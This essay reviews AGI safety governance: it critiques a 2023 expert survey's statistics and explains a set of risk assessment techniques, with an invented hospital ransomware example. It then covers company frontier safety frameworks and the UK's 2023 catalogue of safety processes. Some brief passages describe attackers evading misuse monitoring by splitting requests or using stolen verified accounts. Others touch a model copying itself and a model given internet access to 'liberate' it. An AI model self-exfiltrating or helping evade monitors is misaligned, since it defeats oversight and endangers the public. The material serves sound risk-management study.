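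The team used a Mann-Whitney U test. It takes every possible pair made up of one member of each group and counts how often the member of the first group has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The paper gives the groups as 25 company staff and 13 academics, so there are

25 × 13 = 325

pairs of people, and U cannot be larger than 325. The reported value is 325,295.

The test must therefore have compared ratings rather than people. If everyone had rated all 50 statements, the company staff would have given 1,250 ratings and the academics 650, making 812,500 possible pairs, enough to allow a U of 325,295.

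The trouble with counting ratings is that one person's answers tend to resemble one another. An enthusiast will agree strongly with most of the list, and a test that treats her 50 answers as 50 separate pieces of evidence will take one enthusiast for a crowd. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each person gives *m* ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *r*, then the ratings carry only as much information about the group's average as

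*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. The respondents gave about 45 ratings each. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an illustration, those 45 would be worth 45 ÷ 9.8, or fewer than five. A difference that looks overwhelming with well over a thousand ratings might then be nothing out of the ordinary.

The paper reports a U of 1,106,715 for the comparison between company staff and civil society, which must be an error. The civil society group had at most 13 people, so U could not exceed 812,500 even if it were calculated from individual ratings rather than respondents.

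The averages also make it doubtful that company staff agreed most. The paper lists each sector's average for all 50 statements, and the mean of those figures is 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. This puts academics slightly ahead of company staff instead of well behind. Company staff averaged lower than the others on the 30 statements that everyone had to answer (1.42 against 1.53), but higher on the 20 optional ones (1.43 against 1.19).

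None of this affects the main result, because the 98% figures come from a simple count of answers that anyone can check. If anything, the correction slightly strengthens the case for a consensus, because people outside the companies were about as supportive overall as people inside them.

### The evaluations of 2025

Two years after the survey, The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes reviews of research, released two anonymous expert evaluations of the paper. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), both evaluators had criticisms but rated the work highly and found it valuable for policy, though one of them had a minor conflict of interest.

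The first evaluator's main worry was that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had already conceded that their sample leaned towards experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, and saw some advantages in this. The evaluator's criticism goes further by saying which way this would bias the results, since people who have made a career of reducing a risk will tend to favour measures against it. Respondents inside and outside the companies gave similar scores, but these do little to answer the criticism because the team chose people in every sector for the same kind of expertise. Surveying academics who thought AGI a distraction from present harms would have tested the agreement better than surveying more academics who worked on AGI safety.

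Later summaries can easily exaggerate a survey's result. According to the abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the survey found broad support across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society", but no respondent had said they worked for a government.

*Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the second evaluator's objection that company staff were partly judging their own employers' practices. It also quotes a suggestion that the survey should have had an explicit rule for which statements to include. Schuett and colleagues listed the length of the list of statements, its abstract wording and a few badly chosen examples or phrases as limitations, but they did not list where the statements came from as one.

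This objection can be partly checked against the data. Company staff did not give much higher scores than everyone else to practices that companies already followed or planned, as they should have if they were simply endorsing their own work. The two groups scored dangerous capability evaluations at 1.92 and 1.91, and outsiders scored audits very slightly higher than company staff did. Self-approval therefore cannot explain the results at the top of the list.

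It may still have affected what was on the list. Respondents themselves proposed caps on model size, mandatory standards for interpretability (the ability to understand a model's inner workings) and a workable way for companies to give up on AGI if they could not build it safely. The 51 respondents never voted on these proposals, each of which would probably have divided them more than red teaming did. The 85% average agreement therefore depends on which 50 statements the team wrote.

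The evaluators also found it hard to see how the results supported Schuett and colleagues' statement that their findings suggest AGI companies need to improve their risk management. The criticism is fair when applied to the survey answers alone, since respondents rated what companies *should* do, not what they were doing. The conclusion also depends on the companies lacking the structures in question, and for that the team relied on its own search of public information.

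The most important criticism came from the first evaluator, who wrote that the statements mostly captured agreement in principle, without making respondents face the trade-offs of real governance. The evaluator asked whether they would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Schuett and colleagues had admitted that they did not know why people agreed, and called for research on experts' reasons and on their concerns about putting the practices into effect. They had also acknowledged that the statements lacked detail, but not that the questions left out what a company would have to give up for each practice. More detailed statements could still have left this out.

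Reinstein added in August 2025 that someone should run a similar survey with more careful sampling and question design. Other teams have since asked other experts more precise questions, and the companies' later actions provide another kind of evidence.

The statement on pausing development came closest to specifying what a company would have to give up. A company that pauses can lose its lead, and company staff, who would bear that loss, were less enthusiastic than the other respondents, though most of them still agreed. The statement applied only if a company found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, and each respondent could decide how dangerous that was.

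## The July 2023 proposal for how AGI companies should assess risk

Two months after the survey, Koessler and Schuett addressed its most popular practice, risk assessment. They cited its findings that 98% of respondents wanted a risk assessment before a company releases a powerful model and 94% wanted one before training as well. The survey had not covered what such an assessment would consist of. Koessler and Schuett proposed methods that other industries already used, and warned that professional risk managers would find most of them obvious. They focused on catastrophic risk, by which they loosely meant harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

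### How they chose the techniques

They started with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques. They then added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which they found by reading guidelines and textbooks and talking to risk managers. They found more than 100 techniques, though the standard already included most of the popular ones.

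Koessler and Schuett then excluded four kinds of risk assessment techniques. Some cover only a company's own losses, such as value at risk, which estimates how much money an investor could lose in normal market conditions. Others neglect rare disasters, aim to prevent slips in routine work, or test the reliability of hardware. Koessler and Schuett added that companies should reconsider some of these techniques if circumstances change, for instance if staff routinely oversee a dangerous AI system.

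From the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can handle many interacting causes, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and address future risks. They preferred descriptive techniques to numerical ones because nobody has data on catastrophes that have never happened, but they thought companies should at least try to quantify the risks.

The final list has ten techniques, which they sorted into the three stages of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks.

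### Identifying risks

In a **scenario analysis**, a company picks a few forces that will shape the future, combines their possible outcomes in every consistent way, and asks what risks each combination would bring. For example, combining strict or loose regulation with open or closed models gives four scenarios. A company can also start from an emergency, such as the theft of a model, and work out what would follow.

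The **fishbone method** works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. The harm is drawn as the head of a fish, and the main kinds of cause as its bones. For each kind of cause, the group keeps asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, a plane's tyre fails because the tyres are mismatched, which happened because someone replaced an old one with a newer version.

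**Risk typologies and taxonomies** sort risks into categories, which are based on concepts in a typology and on data in a taxonomy. Their main use is to reveal gaps. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid that classified accident risks by technical cause and path to catastrophe, and found no published work for two of its six cells. Koessler and Schuett advised companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk because any one would probably miss something.

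### Analysing risks

**Causal mapping** is a group exercise in which people write down events connected with a problem, cluster them, draw arrows from causes to effects, and look for feedback loops. Koessler and Schuett suggested mapping what would happen if outsiders audited AGI companies, which might help decide whether auditors should publish their findings. With suitable software, experts from rival companies could take part anonymously.

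The **Delphi technique** collects forecasts from experts, who answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. The organiser circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise them. They repeat this until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts, the technique tends to be more accurate than a simple average or an unstructured discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in the US mental health profession would occur over 30 years. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. A Delphi exercise could have produced probabilities for particular reactions by competitors.

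**Cross-impact analysis** also uses forecasts, but to study how events affect one another. Experts estimate how likely each event is on its own, and then how likely it would be if each of the others happened. Ten events require 10 + (10 × 9) = 100 estimates per expert. A computer checks whether the estimates are consistent and generates likely futures from them. The usual software relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random outcomes and may neglect the extreme ones. Koessler and Schuett rejected Monte Carlo simulation as a separate technique partly for that reason.

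A **bow tie analysis** examines a company's controls, meaning the measures it takes to prevent a harm or limit the damage. In the diagram, the unwanted event is the knot, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls sit between the causes and the event, and reactive controls sit between the event and the consequences. If the event is a model copying itself, a preventive control might be requiring two people to approve access to the training software, and a reactive control might be a program that searches for copies.

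**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** also concerns controls, but it allows for accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. For each control action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, take it in the wrong situation, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons why these unsafe cases might happen. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a researcher who becomes convinced over many conversations that a model is conscious, and gives it internet access to "liberate" it.

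### Evaluating risks

**Checklists** suit small, frequent decisions, such as whether to publish a piece of research. An employee answers a set of questions, and certain answers require her to consult a manager.

A **risk matrix** is a table with the severity of a harm on one side and its likelihood on the other. Each cell has a priority, and the company can attach a rule to each priority, such as requiring staff to always reduce risks in the top category. Where likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggested replacing it with vulnerability, which depends largely on how good the controls are.

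| Technique | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Recommended | Little evidence that the scenarios come true |
| Fishbone method | Recommended | Ignores feedback loops and other interactions between causes |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Strongly recommended | Slow to make and rarely complete |
| Causal mapping | Recommended | Gives no likelihoods |
| Delphi technique | Strongly recommended | Unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast |
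| Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged | Complicated, and can take months |
| Bow tie analysis | Recommended | Assumes a straight line from cause to consequence |
| STPA | Encouraged | Very complex, with no standard way to use it |
| Checklists | Encouraged | Tend to miss risks that nobody has thought of |
| Risk matrices | Strongly recommended | Depend on value judgments and on how finely people divide up the risks |

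"Encouraged" is the lowest of the three ratings. Koessler and Schuett assigned the ratings using their own judgment of the literature, not the results of a trial at an AI company.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a finished model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its risk team worries that criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital network and demand a ransom. The case and its numbers are invented.

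The team starts with a fishbone diagram and writes "within a year of release, criminals use our model to shut down a hospital network" at the head. The bones are the model, its users, the safeguards and the company's own procedures. Under safeguards, someone points out that an attacker could get past the monitoring software by splitting the job into requests that each look harmless, because the software checks only one request at a time. Under procedures, the team discovers that nobody reads abuse alerts at weekends.

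The team then runs a Delphi exercise with five security experts, who estimate how likely the event is with the current safeguards. Their first answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The expert who said 40% explains that attackers could spread their requests over many accounts, which the others had not considered. In the second round, the answers are 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 25%. The answers stay the same in a third round, so the team uses the median, 12%.

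Next comes a bow tie diagram, with "an attacker gets a working attack from the model" as the knot. On the left the team adds two preventive controls: identity checks for customers who want help with security work, and monitoring that follows each account over time. On the right it adds a weekend rota for reading alerts and a way to warn hospitals quickly. The team expects each preventive control to halve the probability of an attack. To be cautious, it counts nothing for the reactive ones. If each preventive control works equally well against attackers who have already beaten the other, the probability falls to

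12% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3%

Finally, the team consults the company's risk matrix. The company does not release a model while any of its risks is rated "high".

| Severity | Under 1% a year | 1–5% | 5–20% | Over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Medium | High | High | High |
| Major | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The team classes a hospital shutdown as major. At 3% the rating is medium, and the company releases the model.

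### How two teams can reach opposite decisions

Now suppose a second team examines the same model, with the same fishbone diagram and the same forecasts. It notices that a criminal could steal the account of a security firm that has already passed the identity check. The firm does security work every day, so the criminal's requests would not look unusual to the monitoring software either. If every attacker who gets past the first control also gets past the second, the probability is

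12% × 0.5 = 6%

The rating is now high, and the company holds the model back. Both teams used the techniques as intended. The first team's mistake is easy to make with a simple bow tie diagram, which doesn't show how controls affect one another.

The teams could also disagree about severity. Koessler and Schuett reserve "catastrophic" for enormous harms, but they cite a matrix by Khlaaf whose definition includes death. If a patient could die because the hospital's systems are down, a team using Khlaaf's definition would move the risk up a row, where even a 3% chance would block the release.

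A risk's rating also depends on how a team describes it. The second team could split its 6% estimate into attacks on public hospitals (3%) and attacks on private ones (3%). Each would then have a medium rating and the company could release the model, although the total risk would be the same. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail.

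Either team could truthfully say that it had done the risk assessment that nearly all the survey's respondents wanted.

### What the techniques cannot do

Koessler and Schuett wrote that the ten techniques were "by no means sufficient" and that companies also needed to test their models for dangerous capabilities and inclinations. In the hospital example, five experts can discuss how criminals would use a model that finds software flaws, but someone has to test whether it really finds them. Koessler and Schuett left such tests out of their review because it covered general techniques, not ones developed specifically for AI.

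The proposal also left open how much risk a company should accept. In its example, someone had already decided that a 3% chance of a major harm was tolerable and a 6% chance was not. None of the ten techniques can show where to set that limit, and later surveys found experts divided over such thresholds.

An assessment has value only if it affects what the company does. Koessler and Schuett thought it might be easier and cheaper to adopt the techniques than to act on the results, and urged companies to set up procedures to ensure that they acted on them. They also warned that people without the right training could create a false sense of security. For new and complex problems, they recommended using several techniques at once and involving a wide range of participants.

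### What companies had adopted by 2025

In 2023 Koessler and Schuett assumed that AGI companies already used some of the techniques, but they found no public sign that any of them had a typology or taxonomy of catastrophic risks. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a company plans to test and control its most capable models, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

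Most of these frameworks follow an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must apply certain safeguards. This is simpler than a full risk assessment because nobody has to estimate how likely the harm is. In the hospital example, such a rule would depend on how well the model finds flaws, not on the difference between 3% and 6%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

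Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a harsher criticism in April 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the piece in a series that gives its authors' own views. The piece examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of them described a process for estimating probabilities or gave a figure for the risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place.

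Collman and colleagues also thought the companies paid too little attention to dangers they had not foreseen or did not understand. For example, Anthropic had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that Anthropic could justify this omission by estimating that the risk was low, but not by citing a lack of understanding. They wanted each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the chance that a test misses something, and the most risk it would tolerate. Outsiders would learn more from even a guess, such as 5% for unforeseen disasters, than from no estimate at all.

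They expected honest figures to show that the work was too dangerous to continue, but their argument for publishing the figures does not depend on that. It is less clear whether the figures would mean much. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) names scarce data and rapid change as major problems for estimating cyber risk, where people at least have past attacks to study. For an unprecedented catastrophe, an estimate of 5% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Numbers can still help to locate a disagreement. The two teams in the hospital example can trace theirs to a single assumption about stolen accounts, which they could then test. If both had written only "moderate risk", they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

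A broader review that December reached similar conclusions about probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best feature of every company's document would have scored 54%.

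Some companies had adopted parts of the methods in the 2023 review. Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how harm could occur, and xAI divided making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. NVIDIA multiplied likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, much as in a risk matrix, though its framework had the lowest overall score. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that published the probability and severity of its risk scenarios, or that defined its acceptable risk by combining the two. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how unlikely such harm had to be.

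These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that. The criteria were also deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how carefully the companies assessed risk in private, but much better evidence that outsiders could not check this.

### Researchers try the methods

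Murray and colleagues carried out a real version of the hospital exercise. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each combining the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. For one model, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They did this in a Delphi study, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between.

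Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The experts also disagreed more as the test problems became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems. In seven of the nine models, which relied mostly on estimates from experts simulated by AI language models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

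They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Koessler and Schuett had left this technique out because they considered it similar to cross-impact analysis. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) has since recommended Bayesian networks for setting numerical limits on cyber risk.

Researchers have also taken up STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to frontier AI, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to derive safety requirements. One requirement is that a company's safeguards must always match its model's capabilities. If they no longer do, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

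### Newer company practice in 2026

OpenAI moved closer to formal risk assessment in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices met new rules in California and the EU. The framework's separate sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them correspond closely to the three stages in the 2023 review. OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It also treats a single round of capability tests as showing the least a model can do, not the most, a distinction that Collman and colleagues had accused several companies of missing. But the section on accepting risk sets no maximum probability of harm, and the risk tiers are based on a model's capabilities rather than its likelihood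 of causing harm.

That September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The decision to strengthen safeguards still depended largely on capability, because reaching this level made stronger safeguards compulsory whatever the estimated chance of an attack. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has replaced the version that Collman and colleagues reviewed, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

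Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks used in other safety-critical industries. Such documents would partly provide the assessment before training that most of the survey's respondents had wanted. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

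Anthropic took up a question that Koessler and Schuett had left for further research: how a company should report its assessments and share them with outsiders. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, the institute behind the 2023 review, welcomed the reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still relied largely on what the company says about itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

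## The UK government's catalogue of October 2023

In early September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, began the government's formal engagement ahead of the AI Safety Summit. One of the summit's five objectives, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), concerned "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". Officials wrote the catalogue to inform discussion of these measures.

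Donelan also asked leading AI companies that month to describe their safety policies under nine headings, and the catalogue covers the same nine. The catalogue, which describes what a good answer might contain, came out with the companies' answers on 27 October, after officials had shown it to the companies. Both cover the same topics because the government chose them, not because each side independently decided that they mattered most. The press release named six companies, but the government's page of policies also lists a seventh, Inflection, which joined late.

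The day before, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had confirmed that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. But the government wasn't proposing a new law. It had chosen a "pro-innovation" approach to AI in a White Paper that March, and officials presented the catalogue as part of that approach. The government addressed the catalogue only to the few companies whose models carried the highest risks, and let them judge which practices suited their models.

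### The July commitments to the White House

Much of the catalogue originated in voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the US government on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven later answered the UK's request.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

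1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it)
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
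7. carry out research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitment on red teaming was the most detailed. Companies would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and harms such as discrimination. But the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. The UK catalogue also covered models that matched the most advanced existing ones.

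Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the July text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could learn from its red team that a model helped attackers, release it anyway and still have kept its promise. They also noted that the text did not make clear whether outsiders would test the final version of a model or an earlier one, and gave no details on how companies would decide whether to open-source a model. The companies disagreed about open-sourcing. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant.

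The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* later gave 16 companies an average score of 52% for how well they kept the commitments.

### The nine processes

Officials wrote that many leading companies had committed in July to six of the nine processes. They suggested two more, and listed responsible capability scaling first. They did not match each process to a commitment, so the table pairs them by subject.

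| Process | What it involves | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | Tying development and release to thresholds and safeguards agreed beforehand | New framework that some companies had begun to use |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for risks throughout their lives | July commitment 1 |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Informing governments, other companies and the public about models and incidents | July commitments 2 and 6 |
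| 4. Security controls, including for model weights | Preventing theft and leaks | July commitment 3 |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a clear way to report flaws | July commitment 4 |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Developing watermarks and similar techniques | July commitment 5 |
| 7. Research on the risks of AI | Studying risks and sharing the findings | July commitment 7 |
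| 8. Preventing and monitoring misuse | Watching how people use a model and limiting harmful use | Added in October |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | Checking training data and removing dangerous material | Added in October |

The July promise to use AI against society's greatest problems has no counterpart among the nine.

Neither of the two additions was very new. To prevent misuse, officials suggested checking customers' identities, with stricter checks for more dangerous models, and rehearsing how to withdraw a model quickly. The GovAI survey had already found nearly unanimous support for monitoring how people use models, and no opposition to identity checks. Officials also suggested asking biosecurity experts to search training data for material that could help someone make a weapon. They warned that removing it might not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer the missing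 information.

The catalogue states that its processes are not listed in order of importance, but responsible capability scaling is a practical place to begin because it draws on the others. Evaluations help show whether a model has reached a threshold, and security controls or limits on use can serve as the agreed safeguards. Responsible capability scaling also addressed the gap in the July commitments by connecting test results to decisions.

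Responsible capability scaling had less company support than the six processes from July, which all seven companies had promised to some extent. The government's press release described several companies as already putting it into practice. Matthew Gray noted in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of MIRI to which Gray contributed, that around the time of the summit Anthropic had published its policy but OpenAI had not yet published its equivalent.

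### Responsible capability scaling

The chapter on responsible capability scaling starts with risk assessment. Officials wanted companies to assess a model's risks both before developing it and before releasing it, since someone might steal or leak a dangerous model the company never meant to release. The assessment would aim to cover all plausible and serious risks, including unlikely ones that could cause severe harm. It would draw on evaluations, red teaming, experience with earlier models, audits of training data and outside expertise. It would also consider the model's benefits, which the survey's statement on risk assessment had not mentioned. A company could repeat the assessment after fine-tuning a model or giving it new tools.

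Next, a company sets thresholds, which are levels of risk that trigger particular actions. Officials wanted thresholds to rest on specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had reached one. Outsiders could then check the company's verdict, and the company would find it harder to dismiss a worrying test result.

The catalogue does not fully specify any threshold. It gives the example of a company that wants to avoid releasing a model that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". Observers could easily disagree about what is significant, so the company would need a criterion they could all check. To take an invented example, it might decide that a model reaches the threshold if it breaks into at least 5 of 20 well-defended test networks without human help, which anyone could verify from the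 test records. Officials also recommended lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would not overshoot a dangerous level before its safeguards were ready. In the invented example, the company might start strengthening its safeguards once a model breaks into 2 networks.

However, a count of networks measures capability, and the thresholds were supposed to concern risk given the safeguards already in place. The same model could exceed a risk threshold at a company with poor monitoring but not at one with good monitoring. Converting "five networks" into a level of risk requires the kind of forecasting Koessler and Schuett had recommended in July, and forecasters with the same information can disagree.

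Officials recognised part of this difficulty. They thought predefined tests were unlikely to detect every risk reliably enough, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts, unexpected findings and information from other companies. These additions are sensible, but each one leaves more to judgement and makes a company's conclusions harder to check.

The risks fall largely on people outside the company, so officials suggested that companies consult those affected and the government when choosing the thresholds, and perhaps publish the thresholds.

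For each threshold, a company commits in advance to the safeguards it must have in place before going further. After adding them, it assesses the remaining risk in case they are inadequate. One possible standard is that the company has reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British health and safety law. By itself, this standard sets no maximum, so a risk could meet it and still be very high. Officials also wanted the company to tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, once the safeguards were in place.

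The safeguards would depend on what the company planned to do next. Officials distinguished continued training, small-scale use such as within the company, large-scale release, new abilities such as internet access, and irreversible steps such as open-sourcing. Some models might be dangerous merely to possess if the company could not protect them from theft, so it would need stronger security before its own staff used them. Officials generally advised trying small or reversible forms of release before large or irreversible ones.

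A company would also prepare to pause training, or to reduce access to a released model, if a model reached a threshold without the agreed safeguards. This includes warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. Warning customers helps because a company that has promised uninterrupted service will find it much harder to withdraw a model.

The GovAI survey's statement called for a pause whenever a company found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Under the catalogue, a company whose safeguards are ready can continue, however capable the model is, unless its assessment of the remaining risk shows that it needs more safeguards. The catalogue's condition is clearer but gives companies more room to continue, so an expert who supported the survey's statement could reasonably have objected to it.

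The chapter ends with ways to hold a company to its policy, including board approval, named people who answer for key decisions, separate roles within risk management, and outside checks that the company is complying. Those checks would not necessarily show whether the policy was strict enough. Soares thought most of the nine headings were fine requests, but he also wanted independent assessments of the risk itself.

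### What to test, and when

The chapter on evaluations and red teaming lists four things companies would test for. The first is dangerous capabilities, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, deceiving or manipulating people, and helping someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The others include societal harms, such as biased decisions, and weaknesses in the system's security.

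The remaining item is what officials called controllability, meaning whether a model tends to use its capabilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. Their example was a model's ability to copy itself and run on other computers, which is an odd choice because it is a capability rather than an inclination. A company could show that its model cannot copy itself and still learn little about what the model is inclined to do.

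Testing would begin before the model exists. A company could test earlier or similar models to see how dangerous capabilities change with size, and use the results to predict what a larger model will do. During training and fine-tuning, it would test the model at checkpoints set in advance to catch warning signs and errors in its predictions. Depending on the results, it could adjust or pause training.

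The most extensive tests come after training and before release. Officials wanted the intensity of these tests to match the risk, taking into account how capable and novel the model is, what people will use it for and how many people it will affect. After release, the developer would keep testing regularly, especially after major updates. A bad result might lead it to strengthen safeguards, limit access temporarily or withdraw the model. Businesses that build products on the model would run tests for their own uses, so the developer would need to give them enough information.

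Testing after release is of limited use for open-sourced models because, as noted in the chapter on capability scaling, nobody can recall them. Testing before release therefore matters far more for these models.

### What outside evaluators should get

The GovAI survey's statement on third-party audits left open what the auditors would be able to do. The catalogue goes into much more detail on this than on most other subjects. Officials advised companies to give outside evaluators:

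- enough time, with more for riskier or more complicated models
- the ability to fine-tune the model
- versions of the model without its safety mitigations
- access to families of related models and to internal measurements, which help to predict how capabilities will grow
- the ability to study the whole system, including content filters and add-ons such as web browsing
- freedom to share and discuss their results, with some restrictions.

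Each of these can change what a test finds. An evaluator who can use only the finished product may see the model refuse to help with a cyberattack without learning what it could do if someone got past the safeguards. Testing without fine-tuning can similarly miss what a model could do if someone stole or downloaded it and trained it further. ARC had tested GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune it.

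Giving evaluators generous access also creates a security risk, because a model downloaded onto another computer could be stolen from there too. Officials therefore suggested that, where security was inadequate, evaluators should work through an interface that keeps the model on the company's computers. The company might then have to provide the equipment for fine-tuning. Officials with the right clearance might need a secure environment for tests involving national security.

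The catalogue is less definite about publication. Companies could stop evaluators from sharing information that is proprietary, could cause substantial harm, or would damage competition in the market. These exceptions are reasonable, but the chapter does not specify who decides when they apply, and a company could regard almost any embarrassing result as proprietary. Officials also did not suggest a minimum number of days for the tests. They said the evaluators' findings would "inform" the company's decision about release, but did not suggest a rule that a bad result must prevent it.

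The catalogue would therefore settle part of the earlier disagreement among three imaginary experts who all supported audits. It is closer to the position of the expert who wanted auditors to be free to publish, with exceptions, but it gives auditors no power to block a release.

Officials wrote that accepted evaluation methods did not yet exist for many relevant properties of models, and that it was unclear how reliable or predictive the existing methods were. Participants in GovAI's workshop had named the same gap in May. This gap also affects the capability scaling chapter, since observers can agree that a model has reached a threshold only if they trust the test. Officials asked companies to help develop better methods and share them, except where sharing a method could show people how to draw out dangerous capabilities.

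### The document's status

The officials offered this "potential menu" without suggesting or mandating any combination of policies. They expected to update the document regularly, and wrote that it probably left out some valuable measures and that others might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable".

The wording reflects this. Many of the practices are phrased as instructions ("Give external evaluators sufficient time"), but the explanations often use "could", "may" and "where possible". A company could adopt two of the nine processes and ignore the rest without contradicting anything in the catalogue. This makes the document easy to accept, so we can infer little from the absence of loud objections about how many people agreed with its contents.

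The government soon described the catalogue more confidently. In its press release of 27 October, it said it was publishing "emerging processes" because safety best practices did not yet exist for frontier AI. Less than two weeks later, a minister told Parliament that the UK had published the catalogue "to share best practice" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), although the text had not changed.

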